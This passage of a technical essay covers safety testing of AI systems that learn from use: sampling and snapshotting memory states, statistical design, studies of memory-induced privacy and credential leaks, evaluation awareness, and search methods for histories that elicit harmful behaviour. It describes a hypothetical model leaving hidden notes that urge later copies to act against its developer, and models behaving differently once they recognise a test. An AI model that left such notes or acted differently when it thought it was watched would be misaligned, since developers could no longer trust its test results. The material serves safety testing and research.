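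Suppose one note in 10,000 makes the model more likely to repeat it, so that it leaves 10% more copies than other notes each time the assistant rewrites its memory. It makes up about 1.2% of the store after 50 rewrites and 58% after 100. A tester who filled a store of the same size with notes from a fresh model would still find only one such note in every 10,000.

Mallen worries about notes that spread harmful goals. In his example, a model dislikes how its developer treats AI systems and sometimes leaves hidden notes urging later copies to do something about it. He calls the risk speculative and says no clear real example exists.

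A commenter on the post argued that selection among text memories should be weaker and more benign than selection in training. If training hasn't produced a model that seeks power, the commenter thinks, use is unlikely to do so, and the first things to spread would be familiar faults such as sloppy work. Selection over longer periods also has fewer rounds in which to act, so a note whose benefits appear only after six months has little chance to spread, and notes that bring benefits sooner will crowd it out. The reply was that deployed models have more reason to think about the future than models in training, because their projects continue and later copies can affect them.

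These replies concern how dangerous the missing histories are. They don't show that an artificial store resembles a real one, and ordinary faults that spread through memory would distort a test too. They do suggest another way to limit the risk, which is to search deliberately for notes that turn a model into a schemer. The commenter doubts that such a search could succeed with current models. If a thorough search failed, that would be some evidence that ordinary use won't produce such notes either, even if the tester's sample of states was unrealistic. The commenter concedes that the argument is weaker for memories that aren't text.

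The objection applies most strongly to memories written in one go. A tester can instead run the real update rule for months of simulated time, so that it keeps and discards notes as it would in use. Five ten-turn sessions a day for 180 days come to 9,000 turns, so 100 such histories need 900,000 answers, which a large developer could afford. The simulation would still leave out effects that pass through the outside world, such as a user taking the model's advice and returning with the consequences, or another agent editing the same files. Replayed memories include these effects, but the old model helped to create those memories.

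*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* repeats Mallen's objection and discusses what developers might do about it. They could pay for expensive artificial memories, if these turn out to be good enough, or test copies at regular intervals during deployment, which would also be expensive. Or they could test without simulating use and hope that the results carry over to deployment. The post expresses cautious optimism about this last option when memories are text and can't move the model too far from the tested version.

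### Histories that look like tests

A model may behave differently if it recognises that its history is artificial. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models. Williams and colleagues compared real conversations with GPT-5.2, replayed ones, and traditional tests. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each record was a test, and searched the original model's reasoning for signs that it knew it was being tested.

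| Measure | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy judges the record to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests |
| Reasoning about how the model is overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

Traditional tests often had obvious giveaways, such as exam-style questions. Replayed conversations are harder to recognise as tests because the user's side is real. This advantage doesn't carry over to simulated users or scripted memories, which may have their own giveaways, such as a user who never makes a typing mistake or whose life contains only events that later turn out to matter.

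If a model infers in session 3 that its user is artificial and records this in its memory, it will treat every later probe as a test. Testers can search readable notes for such remarks, and can ask a separate model to classify whole histories as real or artificial before using them.

### How many independent answers a sample contains

Suppose a tester has 100 states and asks 40 questions in each, which gives 4,000 answers. As with the twenty histories in the section on coverage, answers from one state aren't independent. The intra-state correlation $\rho$ measures how strongly they agree. It is 0 if the state makes no difference and 1 if all the answers from a state are the same. With $m$ probes per state, the variance of the estimated failure rate is larger than for independent answers by the design effect

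$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, this is $1 + 39 \times 0.2 = 8.8$, so the 4,000 answers give about as much precision as 455 independent ones. If the measured failure rate is 10%, its 95% margin of error is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 4,000 independent answers.

For yes-or-no outcomes, $\rho$ is the variance of the failure rate across states divided by $\bar f(1-\bar f)$, where $\bar f$ is the average rate. If the average is 10% and the correlation $\rho$ is 0.2, failure rates across states have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. The tester can estimate $\rho$ in a small trial and then decide how to allocate the rest of the budget.

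| States | Probes per state | Answers to probes | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 4,000 | 8.8 | 455 |
| 100 | 400 | 40,000 | 80.8 | 495 |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 2.8 | 1,429 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 |

With 100 states, no number of probes can be worth more than $100/0.2 = 500$ independent answers. More states are always better for the same number of probes, but someone has to produce them. If a state costs $C$ and a probe costs $c$, the most efficient number of probes per state is

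$$m = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

If the tester must generate 500 answers to create each state, this gives about 45 probes per state, so 40 was a sensible choice. If the states are saved copies from real use and loading one takes no more work than running a probe, two probes are enough. The formula treats the states as independent, so ten saved copies from the same user shouldn't count as ten states.

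### Oversampling rare users

Suppose 1% of users have kept the same assistant for years, and the tester suspects that their copies have changed the most. A random sample of 100 users would include one of them on average and none at all 37% of the time. The tester can instead choose 50 long-term users and 50 others, measure each group's failure rate, and weight each by the group's real share of users:

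$$\hat F = 0.01\,\hat f_{\text{long}} + 0.99\,\hat f_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose a tester samples 100 states, 50 of them from the 1% of users who are long-term. If long-term users' copies fail 20% of the time and the others 1%, the unweighted average is 10.5%, nearly nine times the 1.19% obtained by weighting each group by its share of users. The weighted sample estimates the overall rate only about as precisely as 51 random states would, because half of it describes 1% of the users. In exchange, the tester has 50 states from the group most likely to have problems, instead of about one.

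The same method works for more complicated ways of choosing states, as long as the tester knows each state's chance of being chosen. A state with twice the usual chance gets half the usual weight. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes LASER, a tool that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating. A tester who chose states with a tool like this could find failures faster, but would have to record the selection probabilities to estimate how common those failures are.

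Williams and colleagues suggest the same approach for rare failures, since a sample of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. Random replay is better for failures above a certain frequency, and OpenAI recommends targeted tests for rare but severe ones.

Researchers have used a related method, importance sampling, to estimate the probability of rare outputs. Wu and Hilton (2024) searched for inputs that make small language models produce a rare output, and this worked better than extrapolating from the models' internal activations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes making unsafe versions of a model, which give harmful answers more often, and then correcting for the difference in probability. Suppose a particular harmful answer has a probability of one in a million in the real model and one in ten in the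 unsafe version. About ten of every 100 answers from the unsafe version will be that answer, and each is given a weight of $0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001$. The estimate is then $10 \times 0.00001/100$, or one in a million, from 100 answers instead of several million.

This correction is possible because the tester can calculate how likely each model is to write a given answer, but nobody can calculate how likely a real person is to spend two years building up a particular history. The weights for accumulated states therefore have to come from counts of real users, and any error in those counts carries over into the estimate. If all the failures occur among long-term users, and the tester puts these at 1% of users when they are really 3%, the true failure rate is three times the estimate, however many states the tester has sampled.

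## Testing a saved state: snapshots, probes and baselines

Once testers have a realistic history, they have to find out what it did to the model. Questioning the used model directly causes a problem, because a model that learns from its interactions also learns from the test. Testers can avoid this by saving the state at chosen points and questioning only copies of it. The procedure has six steps:

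1. Build the state. Start a fresh copy and run the first $\ell$ interactions of the history with learning switched on.
2. Save a snapshot of everything that can affect the next output.
3. Load the snapshot into a separate copy and stop that copy from learning.
4. Give the copy a fixed set of probes, reloading the snapshot before each one.
5. Give the same probes to the same model without the accumulated state.
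6. Restore the snapshot, switch learning back on and continue the history to the next checkpoint.

Saving the state reduces the computation a test needs, as in snapshot fuzzing, and keeps the checkpoints comparable. Rerunning the history from the start for each checkpoint can produce a different state each time, since an assistant that summarises its past may word the summaries differently. The tester then couldn't tell whether behaviour changed between two checkpoints because of the interactions or the wording.

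Steps 3 and 4 prevent the probes from changing the state. Suppose the state is the halfway memory from earlier sections, now at 0.8, and every probe is a 0. If the memory learns from the probes, three successive probes test states of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 instead of testing 0.8 three times.

The damage builds up over a long test. Forty probes at each of ten checkpoints would put 360 test interactions into the memory before the last checkpoint, alongside 2,000 real ones. Because the probes are the same each time, the assistant would find its earlier answers to them. If its notes recorded that it had refused a dangerous request at the first checkpoint, it might refuse again at the tenth only because of that note, and the tester would mistakenly report that it had stayed safe for months.

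The comparison in step 5 separates the effect of the history from faults the release already had. Step 6 matters because some problems appear only when the model starts learning again, such as rebuilding a harmful note that someone had deleted.

### Why a rising count of failures can mislead

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough use of this procedure so far in *Remembering More, Risking More*, a study of agents with memory whose users had no bad intentions. They began with a simpler method to show how it fails. They gave an email agent one employee's mailbox from the energy company Enron, with 1,867 emails from January 2000 to August 2001, and counted violations, such as replies that leaked private information or made commitments the agent had no authority to make.

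The cumulative count of violations rose steadily for an agent with memory, but it also rose for an agent without memory. Earlier emails can't have changed the agent without memory, so the emails themselves must explain its rise. Enron was approaching collapse, its staff were sending more emails, and the topics were becoming more sensitive. A cumulative count also can't fall, so even an agent with a constant failure rate would produce a rising line. In similar comparisons on several email streams, agents with memory consistently had more violations than the agent without, but this doesn't show whether the risk grew as the memory filled.

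To find out, they asked the same probes at every checkpoint. Take a memory design $a$, a probe $x$ and a memory built from the first $\ell$ interactions. The label $U_a(x,\ell)$ is 1 if the answer with memory is unsafe, the answer without memory is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to something the agent retrieved from memory. Otherwise it is 0. The rate of memory-induced violations is the average over the probe set $T$:

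$$q_a(\ell) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathrm{Unif}(T)}\,[\,U_a(x,\ell)\,] = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} U_a(x,\ell)$$

If 12 of 40 probes produce such a violation, $q$ is 0.3.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues used Enron mailboxes and two invented streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar. Every 200 interactions, they gave 40 probes to a read-only copy of the memory. They compared eight memory designs with the agent that had none:

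| Design | What it stores | What it retrieves |
|---|---|---|
| Full Memory | Everything, word for word | Everything, in order |
| Short-Term Memory | The latest few items | The latest few items |
| Long-Term Memory | Everything, word for word | The items most similar to the request, whatever their age |
| Generative Agents | Everything, plus reflections on it | A mix of recent, important and similar items |
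| MemoryBank | Summaries of periods of time, in place of the originals | Similar summaries |
| Self-Controlled Memory | Each item and a summary of it | Similar items, often as summaries |
| MemGPT | Several tiers, including summaries of summaries | Similar items, by tier |
| MemTree | A tree whose upper levels summarise the lower ones | Similar branches |

For most designs, $q$ rose as the memory grew. It reached roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the invented streams for MemTree, Self-Controlled Memory, Generative Agents and Long-Term Memory. For Short-Term Memory it stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. On Enron, $q$ was lower, about 0.05 to 0.15, but the designs ranked in much the same order.

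Al-Tawaha and colleagues link the steep rises to two design choices, broad retrieval and summarising. The case against broad retrieval is fairly good, because an agent that searches its whole past by similarity can easily find a matching record about the wrong person. The case against summarising is weaker, because Long-Term Memory never summarises and still had one of the steep rises. They also say that Generative Agents often retrieves summaries, but by their own scoring it retrieves mostly original text.

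Summaries can still do harm in particular cases. In one, an agent had handled two emails about severance pay, £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another. Its memory merged the two amounts into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, which was in neither email.

### How far the rates can be trusted

An AI judge decided which answers were unsafe, and a human annotator checked 855 pairs of answers with and without memory. They agreed on the memory-induced label for 90.6% of pairs, mainly because most pairs contained no violation. The annotator confirmed 81 of the 161 pairs that the judge marked as memory-induced and found none that the judge had missed, so Al-Tawaha and colleagues treat $q$ as an upper bound. The annotator confirmed 62% of the marked pairs for the medical practice and 29% for the registrar. If those shares held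 throughout, a measured rate of 0.4 would correspond to a true rate of about 0.25 for the medical practice and 0.12 for the registrar.

They argue that the judge's errors can't have created the upward trend, because none of the errors depends on how much the agent has stored. This seems doubtful. One common error was to count returning a person's own record to them as a leak. An agent with an empty memory has no record to return, so this error probably becomes more common as the memory fills. The annotator's labels are better evidence that memory does harm. The annotator found 83 unsafe answers without memory and 177 with it, out of 855 each.

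The definition of $U$ can also count chance differences as effects of memory. Suppose a probe produces an unsafe answer half the time, with or without memory. In a quarter of pairs, the answer with memory will be unsafe and the answer without it safe, even though memory had no effect. Tracing the content back to memory removes some of these cases. A simpler safeguard is to run each probe several times in both conditions and take the difference between the failure rates, which also shows when memory makes answers safer.

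Even a perfect measurement of $q$ wouldn't show how often agents go wrong in real use. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used two probe sets: a random sample of ordinary requests and a hard set that had caused a violation for at least one design in a pilot run. They warn that the hard set doesn't give the failure rate in deployment. If one real request in 50 resembles the hard probes and the rest never fail, a 40% failure rate on the hard set means 0.8% in use. If one in five does, it means 8%. Hard probes are useful for comparing designs and checkpoints, because a test with almost no failures can't show a trend. The random set showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

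### Whether content or order matters

To test the effect of order, Al-Tawaha and colleagues kept the number of interactions and the probes fixed and changed only the sequence. In one version, they shuffled blocks of 50 interactions but kept the order within each block. In the other, they shuffled all the interactions individually. The upward trend largely remained in both. MemTree's rate dropped substantially under the full shuffle, which fits its design, because where it places a new item in the tree depends on what is already there.

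They conclude that the accumulated content is the main cause and its order a lesser one. This suggests that a history with the right content in a slightly wrong order may still give testers a useful estimate. But two orders can produce the same violation rate and still lead to different behaviour. Each could cause 12 violations in 40 probes, but on a different set of 12 probes. A tester interested in path dependence should therefore compare the answers probe by probe.

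### Agents that use tools

The study's other experiment needed no judge. It used OpenClaw and SecLaw, platforms for agents that work inside a user's computer, have access to files, credentials and a command line, and keep their memory in plain text files. The team put unique strings in the credential files. An agent could read those files as part of its work, but the test counted a violation if one of the strings appeared in its reply, in a file it wrote or in the log of its tool calls.

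Each of the 20 probes was a routine task that a developer might delegate. In one example, an agent writes itself a note on how to run a health check, and in a later session follows the note and exposes the credentials. The tests varied only the amount of unrelated, harmless material around the note, from none to 20,000 tokens. In all seven combinations of model and platform, violations became more frequent as this material grew. No agent flagged the unsafe behaviour.

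Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest increase and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw and reached 0.30 on SecLaw, but with 20 probes each, those rates represent two and six violations, a difference that chance could easily produce. The agreement across all seven combinations is stronger evidence than any single difference.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest two causes. A longer memory may dilute the agent's attention to safety instructions, and routine work with configuration files may make handling credentials seem normal. Their experiment can't separate the two, because all the added material was developer work. A further baseline could separate them by adding the same amount of unrelated text, about gardening for example. If violations rise as much, length is enough to explain the effect.

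### Predicting a violation before the answer

A memory-induced violation can happen only if the agent has retrieved something unsuitable, so a program can check the retrieved items before the model writes anything. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in the request with those in each retrieved item. It also uses information such as the items' ages and similarity scores. When the monitor predicts a violation, the system can drop the suspicious items, answer without memory or ask for verification.

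The monitor caught 97.0% of violations for the medical practice and 98.4% for the registrar, but its precision, the share of its alarms that were right, was only about 54% and 40%. These precision figures follow from the reported F1 scores of 0.692 and 0.573, since $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, the share of violations caught. The monitor still performed better overall than monitors built on privacy rules for health and student records.

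In use, precision would probably be lower still, because violations are rarer. If 30% of the medical test cases were violations, the monitor must have raised false alarms on about 35% of the safe cases. If only 1% of real requests led to a violation and the false alarm rate stayed the same, the monitor would flag about 36% of all requests, and fewer than 3% of its alarms would be right. Ordinary requests may cause fewer false alarms than probes chosen for difficulty. The monitor also learned from labels given by the judge that marked too many answers as violations.

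False alarms are less of a problem for a tester than for a user. A tester could run thousands of candidate requests against a snapshot, use the monitor to discard those that retrieve nothing suspicious, and have the model answer only the rest.

### Benchmarks that measure gain from experience

Other researchers already compare models with and without accumulated state, but to find out whether experience makes them more useful. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave agents sequences of related problems in six areas, including software, poker and sales forecasting. Each agent solved the sequence once while keeping its experience and once with a reset before every problem. The gain on problem $t$ is the difference in reward:

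$$g_t = r_t^{\text{stateful}} - r_t^{\text{stateless}}$$

In a talk about the benchmark, Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, explained why reward alone misleads. A strong model can collect more reward than a weaker one that is learning, simply because it starts ahead. To compare tasks, the team divides the average gain by the most the system could have gained:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{stateful}} - \bar r^{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{stateless}}}$$

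In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing names. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those 15 it leaves unused. Halfway through, the tables are renamed, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.551 on average with experience and 0.205 without, so its normalised gain was $0.346/0.795$, or about 44%.

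The best system across all six tasks, Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context and no special memory software, gained 25.4%. Experience could also make results worse. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 115 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 hands, whereas the same system without its notes would have won 317.

Asawa and colleagues ran the baseline, the version without experience, only once for each system and task. Their margins of error for gain on each task are the same as those for reward, so the margins leave out chance variation in the baseline. A safety test with a single baseline run would have the same weakness.

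*AgentCL* (Shu et al., 2026) compared two kinds of task stream, one designed so that earlier solutions can be reused and one without that guarantee. The second kind did little to distinguish good memory designs from bad ones. The same is probably true of safety tests, because if nothing in a history resembles the probes, the agent has nothing misleading to retrieve and every design looks safe. The registrar stream avoided this by including students with similar names, such as Michael Johnson and Michelle Johnston.

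These benchmarks are of little use for judging safety. Continual Learning Bench scores reward, gain and cost, so an agent that found an administrator's password in the database and used it to skip its exploratory queries would get a higher gain score. Newer benchmarks also focus on performance. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) compares success rates on advanced tasks with and without practice on related basic ones, and *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests whether agents reuse what they learned at earlier levels of a task.

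The benchmarks also don't use separate probes, because each problem both tests the agent and gives it experience to learn from. But they already generate long histories and run the comparison without state, so adding safety probes to snapshots at the start, middle and end of each sequence would take little extra work.

### Running many histories at once

Each point on a curve such as $q_a(\ell)$ describes one state from one history, so adding probes can't show how the system would behave after a different history. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose trajectory elicitation sandboxes, where many copies of a system go through long series of sessions in parallel. At regular intervals, the sandbox suspends learning and runs benchmarks or red-teaming on each copy.

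In their design, evaluators can write the inputs, which allows controlled comparisons. The inputs can also come from simulated users who react to the system's answers, or from the system's own choices, such as which web page an agent reads next. The feedback can come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflections. The results are meant to show how likely ordinary use is to produce undesirable behaviour, and how easily an attacker could make a well-behaved copy misbehave.

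A system that chooses its own inputs could explore differently if it detects that it is being tested. Probes can also reveal the test. A question about explosives stands out after 2,000 routine emails, so testers should include probes that look like ordinary messages from the same stream, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did.

### Where to place the snapshots

Evenly spaced snapshots are simple and show a trend clearly, but taking one every 200 interactions leaves the tester with no data between the fresh model and interaction 200. This early period can matter a lot. In the experiments on tasks given in pieces, most of the loss had appeared by the second turn. Snapshots at 0, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 interactions would cover early and late changes with seven tests per history.

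Snapshots at fixed points can still miss a sudden change. The tester can measure how much the state changes after each interaction, for example by the share of its notes an assistant has just rewritten, and take an extra snapshot when the change is unusually large. This can miss small changes that matter, because one new line recording that the user is a doctor could alter many answers. The extra snapshots also overrepresent moments of large change, so the tester should leave them out of the average or give them less weight.

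Snapshots are also useful just before and after consolidation, when a system condenses its recent experience, as in ChatGPT's "dreaming" or the sleep phase in Google's research. Only consolidation happens between the two snapshots, so any consistent difference in the answers is its effect. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same content can be harmless in a conversation, unsafe as a lasting memory and critical once an agent turns it into a rule for its work. Snapshots before and after such a step would show whether the content has become more dangerous.

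A repaired agent needs a snapshot after the repair and another after further use. A survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues found little evidence on how repaired agents behave once they start adapting again. Blocking a harmful answer may leave its cause in memory. The tester can remove the harmful note, run another few hundred interactions and repeat the probes the agent had failed.

At least one snapshot should be as old as the oldest state the developer expects in use. The sequences in Continual Learning Bench have 12 to 120 problems, and Asawa describes them as medium-length. A user who sends 20 messages a day passes 120 messages in less than a week. A developer that can't test a history that long can cap the accumulated state at the tested length.

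### What one design costs

Suppose a tester generates 100 histories of 2,000 interactions each, takes a snapshot every 200 interactions, and runs 40 probes on each snapshot. The fresh model is the same for every history, so the tester can use one baseline for all of them, repeating each probe 25 times to measure chance variation.

| Part of the test | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that build the histories | 100 × 2,000 | 200,000 |
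| Answers to probes | 100 × 10 × 40 | 40,000 |
| Baseline answers | 40 × 25 | 1,000 |
| Judge's verdicts on probe and baseline answers | 40,000 + 1,000 | 41,000 |

A full run of the 301 problems in Continual Learning Bench cost $30.40 with Sonnet 4.6 and the whole history in context, or about ten cents per problem. With Gemini 3 Flash it cost $7.60, or about two and a half cents per problem. At these prices, the 241,000 answers would cost roughly $24,000 with Sonnet or $6,000 with Gemini, not counting the cost of judging. Each benchmark problem took several steps, so a short chat message might cost less, but an assistant that rereads 2,000 earlier interactions before each answer would cost much more.

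Without snapshots, the tester would have to rerun each history from the start for every checkpoint, which would take $100 \times (200 + 400 + \dots + 2{,}000) = 1.1$ million answers instead of 200,000. Human checking also takes time. If people review 2% of the verdicts at three minutes each, they need 41 hours. Given how often the judge and the annotator disagreed about violations, 2% could be too little, and the tester might do better to check every answer the judge marks as unsafe.

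Building histories accounts for most of the cost, so using fewer probes saves little money. The design has 1,000 snapshots but only 100 independent histories.

### When the state is a set of weights

Changed weights are easy to copy. The 88 million changing weights in Tandon and colleagues' model take up 176 megabytes at two bytes each, so all 1,000 snapshots in the design above would fit on an ordinary hard drive.

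Stopping the learning is harder, because learning is part of how such a model reads. Tandon and colleagues' model updates its weights every thousand tokens. If the tester took the snapshot just after an update, a 200-token probe with a short answer would end before the next one, so switching updates off would make no difference. With a 20,000-token probe, a model with updates off could attend to only the last 8,000 tokens or so and couldn't store the rest in its weights. It might miss a warning at the beginning of the text, or fail a question about that part that it would answer correctly in real use.

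Only the saved snapshot has to stay unchanged, so the tester can let a copy learn during the probe and then delete it. This takes one copy per probe and measures the model as people will use it. Freezing the copy instead measures only what the earlier history left behind. Running long probes both ways would show how much learning during the probe changes the results. The baseline needs the same treatment, because comparing a frozen used model with a fresh model that is still learning would mix the effect of the earlier history with the effect of learning during the probe.

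Stored memories have a smaller version of this problem. If a system ranks notes by when it last read them, every lookup changes its state, even if nobody adds or edits a note. Reloading the snapshot before each probe deals with this too.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues traced unsafe content to a passage that the agent had retrieved, and their monitor inspected such passages before the model answered. Neither method works on changed weights, which contain no passage to trace or inspect, so the tester can only compare the changed model with the fresh one. If a product combines a long context, a memory store and changing weights, the tester can reset one at a time to find which of them causes a failure. Testing every combination of the three takes eight versions of each snapshot, including the complete state and the fresh model.

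There is little evidence yet about how this works in practice. Asawa and colleagues tested no systems that change their weights, though they plan to add some, and the agents that Al-Tawaha and colleagues studied all kept their memories as text.

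## Searching for histories that lead to harmful states

Even a large random sample of histories will probably miss the rarest harmful states. The tester can also search for the histories that lead to them, using the results of earlier attempts to decide what to try next.

### What the search maximises

The search needs a score for how harmful a state is. Let $z_h$ be the state that a history $h$ leaves behind, $D$ a set of probes, and $H(y)$ a function that is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. The harm score is the average probability of a harmful answer:

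$$J(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid z_h, x)}\,[H(y)]$$

The tester looks for the highest score among histories that are short enough and plausible enough:

$$\max_h J(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |h| \le T, \quad \log P(h) \ge -c$$

Here $T$ is the largest number of turns allowed, $P(h)$ is the probability that a realistic user would write the user messages in the history $h$ given the model's replies, and $c$ sets how unlikely a history may be. Because the model's replies vary randomly, in practice the tester searches for a method of choosing messages and averages its score over several runs.

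This score measures harm that remains after the history has ended, whereas red-teaming usually measures harm during the conversation. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer at turn 12 of one history but afterwards answers every probe safely. In another history, all 30 answers are harmless, but afterwards the model gives harmful answers to 15% of probes on unrelated subjects. A tester who reads only the conversations would report the first history and miss the second, which does more lasting damage.

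The probes should cover different subjects from the history, because otherwise a high score may only show that the model is continuing the same discussion. To measure harm that lasts across sessions, the tester must also start a new session before probing.

Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that bad behaviour may persist long after the inputs that caused it, and the survey of self-evolving agents by Chen and colleagues cites studies in which an unsafe influence lay dormant across several sessions. A tester could therefore probe the state at the end of the history and again after a few hundred ordinary interactions.

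The search will also pick out histories that score high only by chance. Suppose 1,000 histories all leave the model with the same 2% rate of harmful answers, and the tester runs 20 probes after each one. About seven of the histories will still show a rate of 15% or more. The tester should therefore replay the highest-scoring histories and score them again with new probes before believing the result.

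### Random search and adaptive stress testing

Random search draws histories from a user simulator and scores each one. It doesn't use earlier scores to choose later histories, so if one history in 10,000 leads to a harmful state, finding one takes about 10,000 draws on average.

Adaptive stress testing learns as it goes. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when two aircraft are about to collide. They treated the search as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which each choice earns a reward and leads to a new state. The searching program controlled the environment, in this case the pilots' movements, and received these rewards:

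$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{at the end, if the system failed} \\ -d & \text{at the end, if it did not} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at each earlier step} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a fixed bonus for a failure. The miss distance $d$ is how close the aircraft came to each other, so near misses are penalised less than safe encounters. The last reward is the log probability of the chosen movement $x_t$ in state $s_t$. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so likely failures receive a higher total reward than unlikely ones.

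For a chatbot, $x_t$ would be the user's next message and $p$ would come from a user simulator. Suppose $R_E$ is 100 and two five-message histories both lead to a harmful state. In the first, each message has a probability of 0.1, so the total is about $100 - 11.5 = 88.5$. In the second, four messages have a probability of 0.1 and one has a probability of one in a million, so the total is about 77. The search therefore favours the first history.

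Lee and colleagues chose the movements with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the choices it has tried. At each point, it usually follows the branch with the highest value of

$$Q + k\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}}$$

where $Q$ is the branch's average total reward so far, $N$ is the number of visits to that point, and $n$ is the number of times the search took that branch. The second term is large for branches it has rarely tried, and $k$ controls how much this matters.

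The collision-avoidance software kept a hidden memory that the team couldn't read or save. They controlled the simulator's random numbers instead, so they could return to any earlier state by replaying the same choices from the start. A tester can do this with a closed chatbot only if its provider lets them control its random numbers in the same way.

The search covered 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, and 18 of them ended in a near collision. Plain random sampling with the same computing time found none. A search with three aircraft found a rare case in which each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system gave all three the same instruction. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

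An extension of the method compares two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and the older TCAS side by side and rewarded the search for finding encounters in which only one of them failed. Out of 2,700 starting situations, 10 led to near collisions with ACAS X but not TCAS, and 22 led to the reverse. A tester could similarly reward histories after which a model fails a probe that it passes when fresh, which would exclude faults it already had at release.

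### Returning to promising states

Long histories are hard to search when the only reward comes at the end. Go-Explore, an algorithm that set records on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, deals with this by saving the places it has reached. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, adapted it to look for failures. Its first phase works as follows:

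1. Keep a pool of states reached so far, sorted into groups called cells.
2. Pick a cell at random, favouring those with a high estimated value or few earlier visits.
3. Return to that state exactly.
4. Explore from there with random inputs.
5. Add any new cell to the pool. If the cell is already there, keep whichever version has the better score or the shorter history.

Koren and Kochenderfer simulated a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian on a crossing. They compared Go-Explore with tree search and with a neural network trained to cause collisions. When the reward included the distance between car and pedestrian, all three methods found collisions, and the neural network found the most likely ones. Without the distance in the reward, the neural network found no collisions in 50-step simulations, and tree search still did better than Go-Explore. In 100-step simulations, only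 Go-Explore found any. This is only one simulated scenario, but it suggests that saved states become more useful as histories get longer and the reward gives less guidance.

The second phase of Go-Explore starts near the end of a history it has found and trains a neural network to do as well or better from there. It then moves the starting point back one step at a time. This phase improved the results of every method that had found a collision. A tester could use it to turn a strange harmful history into a more ordinary one, and could also shrink the history, as with other failing sequences.

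For an adaptive model, returning to an earlier state is simple if the tester can save snapshots, but choosing the cells is harder. Koren and Kochenderfer grouped states by step number and latest action. In a long conversation, this would put two histories with similar latest messages in the same cell, even if one had filled the assistant's memory with dangerous notes. Step 5 could then discard the more dangerous history. Cells based on the memory's contents, or on answers to a few standard probes, would probably work better.

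### Investigator agents

An investigator agent is a language model that plays the user and tries to bring out a particular behaviour in another model. Anthropic's Petri is one such tool. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well such searches work and how many queries to the tested model they need. It distinguishes tests written in advance, models trained on the tested model's past conversations, and models that learn from its answers during the search.

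Their method is of the last kind. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with four billion parameters to write the user's messages, rewarding it when the tested model failed. They tested five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on three tasks. In the first, the tested model has answered a question correctly, and the search succeeds if the model takes the answer back when the user objects. In the second, the search succeeds if the model ignores a preference that the user stated earlier, such as a diet. In the third, it succeeds if the model produces specified harmful text. The table shows success rates averaged over the five models.

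| Source of the user's messages | Takes back a correct answer | Ignores a preference | Produces harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing benchmark | 4% | 25% | not tested |
| Language model given instructions only | 2% | 8% | 4% |
| Trained model, one message | 42% | 15% | 77% |
| Trained model, two messages | 39% | 19% | 35% |

Huang and colleagues report average success rates of 45%, 19% and 77% with a few thousand queries. These figures use the better of the one-message and two-message versions for each model, which slightly inflates them. Huang and colleagues also say that existing tests find few or no failures. That is true of the first task, but on the second, existing tests found more failures than the trained model did on the three smallest of the five models tested, and fewer on the two largest.

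On the first task with one of the models, both the success rate and the number of successes per query fell as the trained user wrote one, two and then three messages. Huang and colleagues suggest that with more messages it becomes harder to tell which one led to success. The trained user may also start out favouring direct approaches over ones that lead the model away gradually. The decline is a serious problem for testing accumulated states, where the relevant history may be hundreds of turns long. Having the trained user state a general strategy before writing each message helped, raising the success rate from about 40% to almost 80% in one comparison.

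The trained user also tended to settle on one pattern that worked. Training it separately on different examples produced different patterns, though some worked poorly on the full set, so a developer who fixes the first pattern a search finds should expect another search to find a different one.

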